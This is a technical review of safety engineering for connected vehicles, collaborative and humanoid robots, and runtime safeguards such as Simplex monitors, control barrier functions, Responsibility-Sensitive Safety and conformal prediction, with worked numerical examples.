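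In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) simulated a busy motorway where half the vehicles shared their detections. Without sharing, a car correctly located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m, because others blocked its view. With perfect sharing, it located 98%. Typical satellite positioning errors lowered that share by only about three percentage points, but they also added about one ghost vehicle for each 50 m of distance from the car. Very noisy sensors combined with these errors raised the number of ghost vehicles to about four per 50 m. The simulation counts a vehicle as correctly located if the error is less than 5 m, which is wider than a traffic lane, so the 98% could include cars placed in the wrong lane.

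Lost messages did less damage in the simulation because several vehicles usually reported the same object. Only 35% of messages sent from 500 m away arrived, but the losses reduced the share of correctly located vehicles at that distance by about 8%. This protection depends on many connected vehicles being nearby. On a quiet street, the car beyond the parked van may be the only one that can report the pedestrian.

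Wang and colleagues also found their method robust on real recordings. It scored 65.7 on V2X-Real with position errors of up to 1 m and heading errors of up to one degree, and losing 30% of feature packets lowered its score by 0.6 points. But the packet-loss test dropped only feature packets, and most of the accuracy comes from the lists of boxes. The test also dropped packets at random, so it does not show what happens when several whole messages in a row are lost.

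### Do real radios meet the requirements?

3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, sets separate requirements for each use, as does the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group. Under 3GPP's requirements, sensor data should arrive within 100 ms with 99% reliability at lower levels of automation. Highly automated platoons need 10 ms and 99.99%, and vehicles coordinating an emergency manoeuvre need 3 ms and 99.999%. Vehicles send ETSI's basic status messages between one and ten times a second.

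In one experiment, Wu and colleagues reduced the lidar data until it fitted within the radio's capacity. Latency was then about 31 ms, but about 38% of the packets did not arrive. By the figures above, the link was fast enough for basic sensor sharing but far too unreliable, and it met neither the latency nor the reliability requirement for platoons.

Repeating a message makes it more likely to arrive, but takes time. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 38%, a sender needs five attempts for a better than 99% chance that at least one arrives. At ten messages a second, the fifth goes out 0.4 seconds after the first, by which time a car at 15 m/s has travelled 6 m. The failures may not be independent, because a lorry that blocks the signal may block all five attempts.

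This is one installation with four transmitters, and its radios predate the generation covered by 3GPP's strictest requirements. Short status messages may get through more often than lidar data. Even so, the gap between 62% and 99% is too large for a designer to assume that a radio meets the standard. Engineers need to measure losses on the roads where the system will operate, including how long the interruptions last.

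### Controllers that learn to cooperate

Vehicles can also learn how to cooperate. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) used reinforcement learning to train simulated vehicles to cross a four-way junction. At each step, training penalises combined actions that fail to keep the vehicles far enough from one another and from the edge of the road, as determined by formulas called control barrier functions. The controller scored higher than two others trained with simpler penalties, one based on distance and the other on the time left before a collision.

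The score adds one point for each vehicle that gets through the junction and subtracts one for each collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving. A controller with 100 crossings and 5 collisions would score higher than one with 90 crossings and none. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but no road authority would accept that trade-off. The collision penalty applies only during training, so nothing stops the finished controller from choosing a dangerous action. The simulated vehicles were model-sized, drove at up to 1 m/s and were all automated. On a real road, they would share the space with human drivers, pedestrians and cars whose controllers other companies had trained differently.

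### Can a car believe what it receives?

V2X messages carry digital signatures that let the receiver check that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody has altered it. The system depends on the organisations that issue the digital certificates. *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a security researcher's view that the architecture is sound, but that its implementation is a problem and those organisations are the weakest link.

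A message with a valid signature can also be wrong, because a car with a faulty satellite receiver will still sign its incorrect position. Receiving vehicles can compare messages with their own sensor data and with reports from other vehicles, and ignore a sender whose data repeatedly disagree. This check is least reliable for the most valuable messages, which describe things the receiving car's own sensors cannot detect, such as the pedestrian behind the van.

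A safer approach is to let messages make the car more cautious but never less. If a message falsely reports a pedestrian, the car brakes unnecessarily, but it can limit the risk of a rear-end collision by slowing gently. If a message reports that the road hidden behind a van is clear, the car should still not pass the van any faster. The same applies when no message reports an object there, since senders may leave out objects they detected with low quality. Platooning cannot follow this rule, because vehicles need to trust messages from the vehicle ahead to keep such short gaps.

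Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the vehicles come from different manufacturers. Sensor-sharing messages include the sender's estimate of its uncertainty, which the receiver can use to weight each report. If one manufacturer's cars understate their uncertainty, another manufacturer's car may give more weight to an inaccurate position they report than to its own more accurate one. To find the cause, investigators would need time-synchronized logs from both cars and a record of which software versions were running.

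Intermediate fusion would make manufacturers even more dependent on each other, because a network can use another network's features only if it has been trained to interpret them. One company's software update could then make another company's cars less accurate. Sharing lists of objects avoids most of this problem, because manufacturers need to agree only on the format and meaning of the message.

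### Driving without a connection

Many engineers argue that an automated vehicle must remain safe with no connection at all, and low V2X adoption supports their view. In China, 4% of new cars have V2X. Even if 4% of all cars on the road had it, both cars would be equipped in only 0.16% of encounters between two cars, or one in 625. Sensor sharing covers more encounters because one equipped car can report many others, but it works only where an equipped car is in the right place.

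Connections also fail for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. Roadside units that use DSRC must stop transmitting on the date a regulator sets for ending its use in the United States. A car that needed their messages to drive safely would then become unsafe.

There is also little accident data to justify relying on V2X. Some EU countries report up to 20% fewer accidents, according to ERTICO's *Commission report on progress and new priorities for ITS deployment*, but they attribute this to intelligent transport services and infrastructure improvements in general, so the figure does not isolate the effect of messages between vehicles.

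By this argument, a vehicle can use a connection to drive more efficiently as long as it can do without the connection before the loss becomes dangerous. A car approaching the parked van can do this easily by choosing a speed at which it could stop if a pedestrian stepped out, and treating any warning as a bonus. This is harder for a platoon, because its vehicles have already given up the distance they would need. They should close up only if they can survive hard braking by the leader at the moment the radio fails, and still have room to open the gaps again.

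## What changes when a robot shares its workspace with people?

Unlike a vehicle in a platoon, a robot arm can usually stop without endangering anyone, so people can work close to it. This puts them within its reach, and in some applications the arm may touch them. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using collaborative robots. Most of these robots still do separate tasks next to people or take turns with them.

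### Ways of protecting people

Integrators, the companies that combine a robot, its tool and its safeguards into a working cell, can choose among four methods or combine them.

| Method | What the robot does near a person | What the sensors must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | Holds still with its motors powered | A person entering, and any movement of the robot |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as the person guides it | Whether the person is still holding the control |
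| Speed and separation monitoring | Keeps moving, but at a safe distance | Where the nearest person is |
| Power and force limiting | Keeps moving and may touch the person | Contact, and the robot's own speed and position |

Only two methods require the system to detect people at a distance: monitored standstill, and speed and separation monitoring. A neural network could therefore replace a scanner only in these two. Power and force limiting uses measurements from the robot itself, which DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists as force or joint torque, speed and position. The robot needs a speed limit because it takes time to react after it detects contact, and a position limit to keep it away from workers' heads. If the limits suit the tool and the task, a network that misses a worker does not weaken this protection.

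Sources differ on whether a monitored stop counts as collaboration. EU-OSHA includes it, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 leaves it out of the robot's collaborative capabilities (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). The standard presumably excludes it because the robot and the person do not move at the same time.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether it can move away. In quasi-static contact, the body part is trapped, such as a hand caught between the robot arm and a workbench, so the force lasts. A brief knock in free space is transient contact, and the limits for it are mostly twice as high. The table gives some of DGUV's limits, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted.

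| Body region | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped | Limit for a brief knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | No increase |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No increase |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | Double |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | Double |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | Double |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | Double |

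A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg object. The contact has to stay within both limits, and DGUV wants the cell to be laid out so that contact with the head is impossible.

The pressure limits come from tests that recorded the pressure at which 100 volunteers began to feel pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. Contact within the limits can therefore hurt, although it should not injure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications on injuries, and DGUV considers them conservative. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of such limits, describes newer experiments that measure impacts directly and distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain a person can tolerate.

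A simple calculation shows how these limits restrict the robot's speed. Suppose that the robot's moving parts act like a mass m and hit a body part that cannot move away. If the body part compresses like a spring of stiffness k, the robot's kinetic energy determines the peak force F:

½mv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(mk)

DGUV gives a stiffness of 75 N/mm for the hand, 25 N/mm for the chest and 150 N/mm for the forehead. With a moving mass of 5 kg and the force limits for brief contact, the robot could move at up to 0.46 m/s near a hand, 0.79 m/s near a chest and 0.15 m/s near a forehead. If a heavy workpiece doubles the mass, these speeds fall by 29%. The real speed limits are lower because the motors keep pushing until the robot reacts and hard edges raise the pressure. Integrators therefore measure forces and pressures on the finished cell with a spring-mounted sensor.

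### Why a safe arm with a sharp tool is not safe

Pressure is force divided by contact area. If an arm presses a padded surface of 2 cm² against a hand with the permitted 140 N, the average pressure is 70 N/cm², well below the limit of 190 N/cm² for the most sensitive part of the hand. The same force through an edge 20 mm long and 1 mm wide produces 700 N/cm². To stay within the limit with that edge, the arm could push with no more than 38 N. With a blade of the same length but 0.1 mm wide, it could push with only 3.8 N, which is too little for most work.

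Even that calculation understates the danger of the blade. The volunteers were tested with a flat metal probe with rounded edges, so the limits don't show when skin tears or a blade cuts. The *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) begins to fill this gap with thresholds for shearing contact on hands and fingers, using pig tissue as a substitute. Until such limits are established, an integrator has to cover the blade or make sure the robot stops before the tool can reach anyone.

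### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

This is the practical reason the standard applies the word "collaborative" only to applications. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. Part 2, which used to cover the robot, its tool and associated equipment, now also covers the workpiece, the program and the other machines involved. The list of tasks that the risk assessment must consider has grown from 10 to 22.

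The new edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, so integrators who use power and force limiting now have to measure contact forces and pressures to comply with the standard. However, the contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) lists the annex with the contact limits as informative, so it is guidance, whereas the annex on separation distance is binding.

Part 1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts of no more than 10 kg, cannot exceed 250 mm/s and cannot press with more than 50 N. It must meet these limits by its construction, without relying on safety functions. All other robots are Class II. Safety functions need at least PL b in Class I and PL d in Class II. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N on the smallest test area, 0.5 cm², produces 100 N/cm², below the onset of pain anywhere on the body.

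But the class applies to the arm without a tool. If a Class I arm pressed the 1 mm edge from the example above against the back of a hand with its full 50 N, the pressure would be 250 N/cm², which is too high. The application may then need a more reliable stop than the robot provides. Ferraro and colleagues explain that if stopping safely requires both a robot function at PL b and a tool function at PL c, the combination reaches PL b at most. The integrator can improve the robot's function or add an independent one.

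Part 2 bases the required performance level (PL) on the risk but also provides default values. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these as PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop or a reduced-speed function. Designers can adopt these values or justify others with a more detailed risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with the defaults informative, but ISO's contents page lists it as normative, so designers should not treat it as optional.

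### What a learned detector adds

Light curtains and laser scanners respond to any object, so they do not need to recognise a person. Their makers can specify what they detect in physical terms, such as the size of the smallest object they can detect. The drawback is that they respond in the same way to a cart and a worker, or to a leg and a head.

With a network that labels people and body parts, the robot can keep its speed when a cart passes and slow down more for a head than for a thigh. Software can also predict where a person will move next. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* lists prediction methods with errors 20% to 30% lower than those of older networks, and one study with 32% fewer near misses. Lower average errors help in planning smooth movements, but they are little evidence that a safety function can cope with a worker who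 suddenly reaches for a falling part, as it must.

As with any learned component, errors are more likely in scenes that differ from the training data. The robot may hide a worker's arm from the camera. A worker may crouch or lie under a bench in a posture that rarely appears in the training images, and gloves or protective clothing can make a hand look unfamiliar. A stereo camera calculates depth by matching points in two images, and reflections from shiny metal can produce false matches, so the software may recognise a hand correctly but put it in the wrong place.

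### The speed gained from recognising body parts

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Daniel Bricher and Andreas Müller of Johannes Kepler University in Linz measured both the benefits and the errors of using neural networks to locate a person near a robot. A KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A depth camera recorded the scene, and one of four networks located the person. When the person came too close, the robot slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the limits. The system combined separation monitoring with power and force limiting, and allowed slow collisions.

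Bricher and Müller found those speeds by driving the robot into a force sensor ten times at each of five speeds. The caps were 50 mm/s near the head or lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, arms or chest, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. These are much lower than the speeds from the spring formula, partly because they used the stricter limits for clamping. The robot could move at 1,600 mm/s when nobody was near.

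They then compared the networks' position estimates with those from a motion-capture system while the person stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted boxes. The cycle times below are averages of ten runs, with standard deviations.

| How the system detects the person | Longest measured delay | Allowance for depth error | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 40 cm | 24.8 ± 2.3 s |
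| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 33 cm | 25.6 ± 0.4 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 21 cm | 22.8 ± 1.2 s |
| Labelled body parts | 812 ms | 15 cm | 22.8 ± 0.4 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 ± 0.6 s |
| No detection, always slow | – | – | 35.1 s |

The best networks cut the cycle time by about 15% compared with the scanner and 35% compared with a robot that always moved slowly. The two networks that distinguish parts of the body effectively tied. Both probably did well because they let the robot use the speed cap for the nearest body part, whereas the scanner made it slow to 50 mm/s whichever part was closest. A smaller safety distance does not explain the result for the network that labels body parts, because its delay and depth error total 1.45 m for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, against 0.69 m for the network that locates joints.

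In some poses, the network that draws boxes missed the person entirely. The joint network performed poorly on partly hidden arms. An outstretched arm is the part of the body most likely to reach the robot first, but both body-part methods performed poorly on outstretched arms at a distance. When the person sat 5.5 m from the camera with arms stretched out, the network that labels body parts misplaced the left forearm by more than 0.9 m on average in one direction.

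The allowances for position error are too small for a safety function. Bricher and Müller set them to the average error plus one standard deviation. If errors followed a normal distribution, about one in six would exceed that value. The delays are also only the longest measured in five minutes on each network, so longer ones could occur.

They describe the work as a feasibility study and acknowledge that it involved only one person and one task and lacked a formal statistical test. They did not test several cameras together or the system's response to faults. The experiments are good evidence that recognising body parts can save time, but they do not measure how often the robot would move too fast next to a person, which is the figure needed for a safety assessment.

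### Two designs with more cautious rules

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* uses a less detailed approach, in which the camera system divides the area around the robot into three zones. The arm runs at full speed when people are only in the outer zone, slows when someone enters the middle zone and stops when someone enters the inner one. Automated vehicles do not slow the arm. A conventional motion detector supplements the network, mainly to find people who are partly hidden or whose protective clothing the network does not recognise.

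The motion detector is a sensible addition because it fails for different reasons from the network, but it may miss someone who stands still, and it reacts to the vehicles the robot is supposed to ignore. If the network's "vehicle" label can cancel the motion alarm, a wrong label removes both protections, but without that override every passing vehicle slows the robot and the time saving disappears. The project description does not explain how the system resolves this conflict, and it gives no error rates or cycle times.

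The overhead-camera system from about 2021, in which a rule compares boxes around the worker and the robot, has a simpler weakness in its training data. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reports that this data included about 1,000 labelled images of the robot and 2,000 images of people from COCO, a general photo collection. Most COCO photographs show people from ordinary viewing angles, while the camera in the cell looks down on workers' heads and shoulders. The team added 29,028 simulated images, which improved recognition of the robot but not of people.

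The team tested the network on 8,007 images, also a mixture of real and simulated. Their guidance shows examples of correct detections but does not report how often the system missed the worker or how much time it saved. They tested with one worker and one robot. Once the network has found the worker, the rule is cautious, because it ignores height and treats a hand well below the robot's arm as an overlap.

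### Robots that choose their own movements

Contact limits are easiest to check when a robot repeats the same path. According to DGUV, an integrator who plans carefully may need to measure only a few contact situations, and should check them again after the program changes. A vision-language-action model generates a new movement each time, so the integrator has to measure the worst combination of speed, arm position and contact point that the robot's safety functions allow. DGUV also does not allow integrators to rely on a limit that is not a safety function. The tests therefore have to assume the robot's maximum speed and force, even if the model has learned to move gently.

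Such a model may also choose what to pick up. An arm that is safe when holding a cardboard box becomes dangerous when it picks up a screwdriver, even under the same speed limit. The risk assessment therefore has to include every object within reach, and the simplest precaution is to keep sharp objects out of the robot's reach.

A robot's success rate at its task does not measure how dangerous it is to the people nearby. "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At 60 attempts an hour, that would mean 2.4 failures an hour, but most of them might be harmless, such as a part left in the wrong place. The robot could also complete a task successfully while swinging its elbow past a worker's face. To estimate the danger, testers would have to count how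 often the robot came too close or pressed too hard, and how often people were near enough to be hurt.

### When a robot has to balance

For a fixed arm, cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually a safe last resort. A two-legged humanoid that loses power may fall on a nearby person. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 530 joules, roughly 1,700 times the kinetic energy of the heaviest Class I robot at its top speed. If the humanoid fell like a uniform rod 1.7 m tall, its top would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

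A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it stops, perhaps by taking another step, and then kneel or sit before it switches off its motors. The balance controller and its sensors have to keep working throughout, so they become part of the safety function. This includes any neural network that controls balance, even when a certified scanner triggers the stop. Monitored standstill is also harder because a standing humanoid constantly makes small corrections and may have to step when someone bumps into it.

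Power and force limiting has the same difficulty. A fixed arm can go limp or reverse after contact, but a humanoid that does so may lose its balance and lean its weight on the person. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that controllers designed to respect contact limits guarantee safety only if their models of contact and injury are right. A model of only the humanoid's arm would omit the force from the rest of its body as it falls.

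ISO 10218 is of limited help here. Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II, because the weight of the base counts towards the 10 kg limit, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 2 excludes mobility from its scope. The standard can guide the design of a humanoid's arms and tools, but the integrator needs other evidence that the robot can stop without falling. Without that evidence, it is safer to keep people farther away than the robot could reach or fall, but then they no longer share a workspace with it. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this problem, but it can't handle stairs or uneven floors.

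## Can a simpler safeguard make an imperfect model safe?

A fixed robot arm can be safe to work beside even if a neural network plans its movements badly, because a certified scanner can stop it. Engineers seek similar protection for cars and other machines that cannot simply cut the power. They add a simpler component, which they can check by conventional means, to override the learned one before it causes harm.

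### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the standard design, called Simplex, in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system is as safe as one and has the abilities of the other. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine but does not have to be trusted. A safe controller does something simple, such as braking to a stop. A monitor decides which controller's command reaches the motors or brakes.

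The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at 20 m/s and the safe controller can brake at 6 m/s², so the car needs 33.3 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it cannot wait until the lorry is 33.3 m away, because the network could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car would then be about 2 m closer and need 34.3 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to predict the next state and switch when the lorry is 36.4 m away.

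Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to a rod that a motorised arm balances upright. A small neural network did the balancing, with a classical controller as the backup. To describe the states from which the backup can recover, they used the condition

xᵀPx < 1

Here x contains the angles and angular velocities of the arm and the rod, and the matrix P defines an ellipsoid around the upright position. The monitor calculates this value every 2 ms and switches to the backup when it reaches 1. It returns control to the network only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When someone pushed the rod, the network began to lose control, the backup steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

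The monitor also switches to the backup if the network's output is late. The network runs on Linux, where delays vary, while the monitor and the backup run in an isolated part of the same chip with predictable timing.

Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction because computing time was limited. They relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region, and never saw a failure. They also ran simulations from states on the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered every time. These results are encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that such sampling cannot prove that every state inside the ellipsoid is recoverable.

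The recoverable region is harder to calculate for a machine that moves among obstacles. For a small rover, the same team used limits based on lidar distances instead. Some newer designs calculate more while the machine is running. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes variants that check a whole sequence of proposed commands and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. The region can also change. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical fault may alter the machine's behaviour so much that the original backup no longer works. With worn brakes, the car in the example above would have to switch to its backup earlier.

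### Synergistic Simplex

An earlier design called Perception Simplex protects a car against obstacles that its neural network misses. Its safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm, which is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, the algorithm would detect any obstacle at least 0.5 m tall within 40 m. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² could then drive at up to 19 m/s and still stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it also stops the car for harmless objects beside its path.

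*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the location of the obstacle it missed and lets it plan again. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. The safety layer also uses the learned lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the throttle without braking for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that lane.

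Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee against missed obstacles still holds when the layer uses such an output, provided that the output and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other. The layer may not use an output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one error could then make both layers fail.

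They tested the lane link in simulation, with ten runs per case. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands that the driving model had produced on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

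They tested the replanning link separately in another simulator, where the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. They have not yet tested both links together.

The guarantee holds if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues also assumed correct lane detection in their tests. They justify this by comparing lane detection to the brakes, which a car needs in any case.

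That comparison is less convincing when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action 50% of the time, a missed obstacle alone does so 80% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both errors occur, the paper's formulas give a probability of an unsafe action of 90% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex. A joint failure is plausible because, in the tests, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

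### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the network's whole command. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction, which changes the command only as much as safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe states as those where a function h(x) is zero or positive. Such a function can be thought of as a safety margin. The machine stays in the safe set if every command satisfies

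dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, a safety filter picks the one closest to what the network requested.

For a car approaching a stopped lorry, the distance d seems the obvious choice for h. But d changes at the rate −v whatever the brakes are doing at that instant, so the condition does not restrict the brake command. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) explains that such an h is not a valid control barrier function. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

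h = d − v²/(2a)

Here a is the hardest braking available. If the car brakes at a rate u, h changes at the rate −v + vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

The table uses a speed of 20 m/s, maximum braking of 6 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the lorry | Margin h | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 46.7 m | None |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 5.0 m/s² |
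| 33.3 m | 0 | 6.0 m/s² |

With this γ, the filter starts to require braking at 73 m. If γ were 2, it would start at 43 m and require much sharper braking.

The calculation fails if a is wrong. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 m to stop. At 60 m, the filter would still calculate a margin of 26.7 m, but the car would hit the lorry at about 23 km/h even if it immediately braked as hard as it could. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses this problem with barrier functions that adapt to changing limits on the controls.

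A valid h is hard to find for more complicated machines. Schoellig and colleagues describe two alternatives. Reachability analysis calculates the largest safe set in advance on a grid of states, but with 100 grid points for each of six variables, it needs a trillion cells. A predictive safety filter searches during operation for a backup path that ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. If it finds one that starts with the network's command, it lets the command through. This avoids the grid, but the computer has to solve a harder problem in every cycle. Filtering also takes a lot of computation when many vehicles constrain one another, so Xu and Alrifaee used barrier functions only when training their cooperating vehicles.

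### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because on a busy motorway it may have no escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident, as long as others behave within reasonable limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) translates five common-sense rules into formulas, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

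For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking assumed for it. The rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b_r or harder. If the distance falls below d_min, the rear car has to respond in this way until the distance is safe again.

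*SafeCast* (2025) uses a reaction time of 0.8 seconds for motorways. The table combines it with illustrative values for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a_acc = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 51.6 m |
| Rear car reacts in 0.2 s | 26.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 93.2 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 62.9 m |
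| Front car can stop instantly | 107.9 m |

The formula turns a question about the future into a condition that a computer can check immediately, so it can serve as the switch in a Simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this arrangement, in which the safe controller takes over when the distance is too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

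These proofs depend on their assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the original formula compares only the positions where the cars come to rest. For example, a car braking at 9 m/s² from 30 m/s and a car ahead of it braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s both need 50 m to stop, so with no reaction time the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car gains 10 m on the front one before their speeds match, and would hit it if the initial gap were less than that. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. The paper adds a term to cover it.

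Koopman and colleagues also point out that slopes, bends, tyres and ice all affect braking. If engineers chose values for an icy hill, the car would leave impractically long gaps on a dry road. They suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small sets of conditions, each with its own limits. The proof then holds within each set, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car is using the right set.

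### When the safeguard uses the same perception

RSS and barrier functions both require the positions of other road users as input. If the detector places a lorry 60 m away when it is really 35 m away, the barrier filter above requires braking of 2.0 m/s² instead of 5.8 m/s². If the detector misses the lorry completely, there is no distance to put into the formula.

A sound controller can do little with bad measurements, as a simulation by Miao and colleagues illustrates. Their cruise control used the RSS following-distance formula to brake in dangerous situations. When the simulator supplied the true positions, all 54 scenarios ended safely. When two neural networks estimated the positions, only the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely. In the 45 with fog and rain, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane, though a following-distance rule cannot keep a car in its lane. Miao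 and colleagues deliberately chose extreme weather, so their failure rate is not an estimate of the rate on real roads.

One remedy is to give the safeguard its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. If each fails once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy spray could blind a camera and a lidar together. Extra sensors also add false alarms. If either subsystem can trigger the brakes and each does so needlessly once in 100 hours, the car brakes needlessly about once in 50 hours. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but a miss by either would prevent the car from braking.

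### Error bounds and corrected perception

Another remedy is to limit the perception error and design the controller for the worst case. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of possible detector outputs. The detector's actual output must always lie in M(x) under the stated conditions, and the controller must keep the machine safe for every output in M(x). Engineers can prove the second requirement mathematically but usually have to test the first on data.

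A measurement-robust control barrier function builds a bound on measurement error into the safety filter. In the lorry example, if the measured distance is wrong by at most 5 m, the filter can subtract 5 m from it before calculating h. The car then brakes earlier, even when the measurement is exact. The bound cannot cover a lorry that the detector misses, because the error then has no limit.

The correction method of Miao and colleagues, described earlier, is a perception contract in reverse. The car does not know the true state while driving, so the method estimates a set of possible states. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if this set always contains the true state, but it did so in only 91.2% of their test data. They trained the estimator on about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. More data might improve it, but they acknowledge that no method based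 on data can guarantee that the set always contains the true state.

### Unfamiliar inputs and conformal prediction

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is designed to detect when the network receives inputs unlike its training data. It might compare the network's internal features for an image with those for the training images, or run several separately trained networks and measure how much their outputs differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the machine slows down or hands control to a backup.

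Developers can set the alarm threshold so that few familiar images trigger it, but they cannot calculate how many unfamiliar images will, because they have no representative sample of images they did not anticipate. A network can also be wrong about an image that looks familiar. Even a low rate of false alarms may be too high, since at ten images a second, an alarm on 0.1% of familiar images means 36 false alarms an hour. Bansal and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but do not guarantee safety. Ullrich and colleagues add that handing over to a traditional system works for many kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do.

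Conformal prediction offers a precise guarantee, though a limited one. Suppose that a network estimates the distance between a robot and a worker. Engineers compare n estimates with the true distances and sort the errors by size. To get a range that contains the true distance with a probability of at least 1 − ε, they take the error at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 measurements and ε = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 12 cm, the range is the new estimate plus or minus 12 cm. This works for any network, however inaccurate, because a worse network simply produces a wider range.

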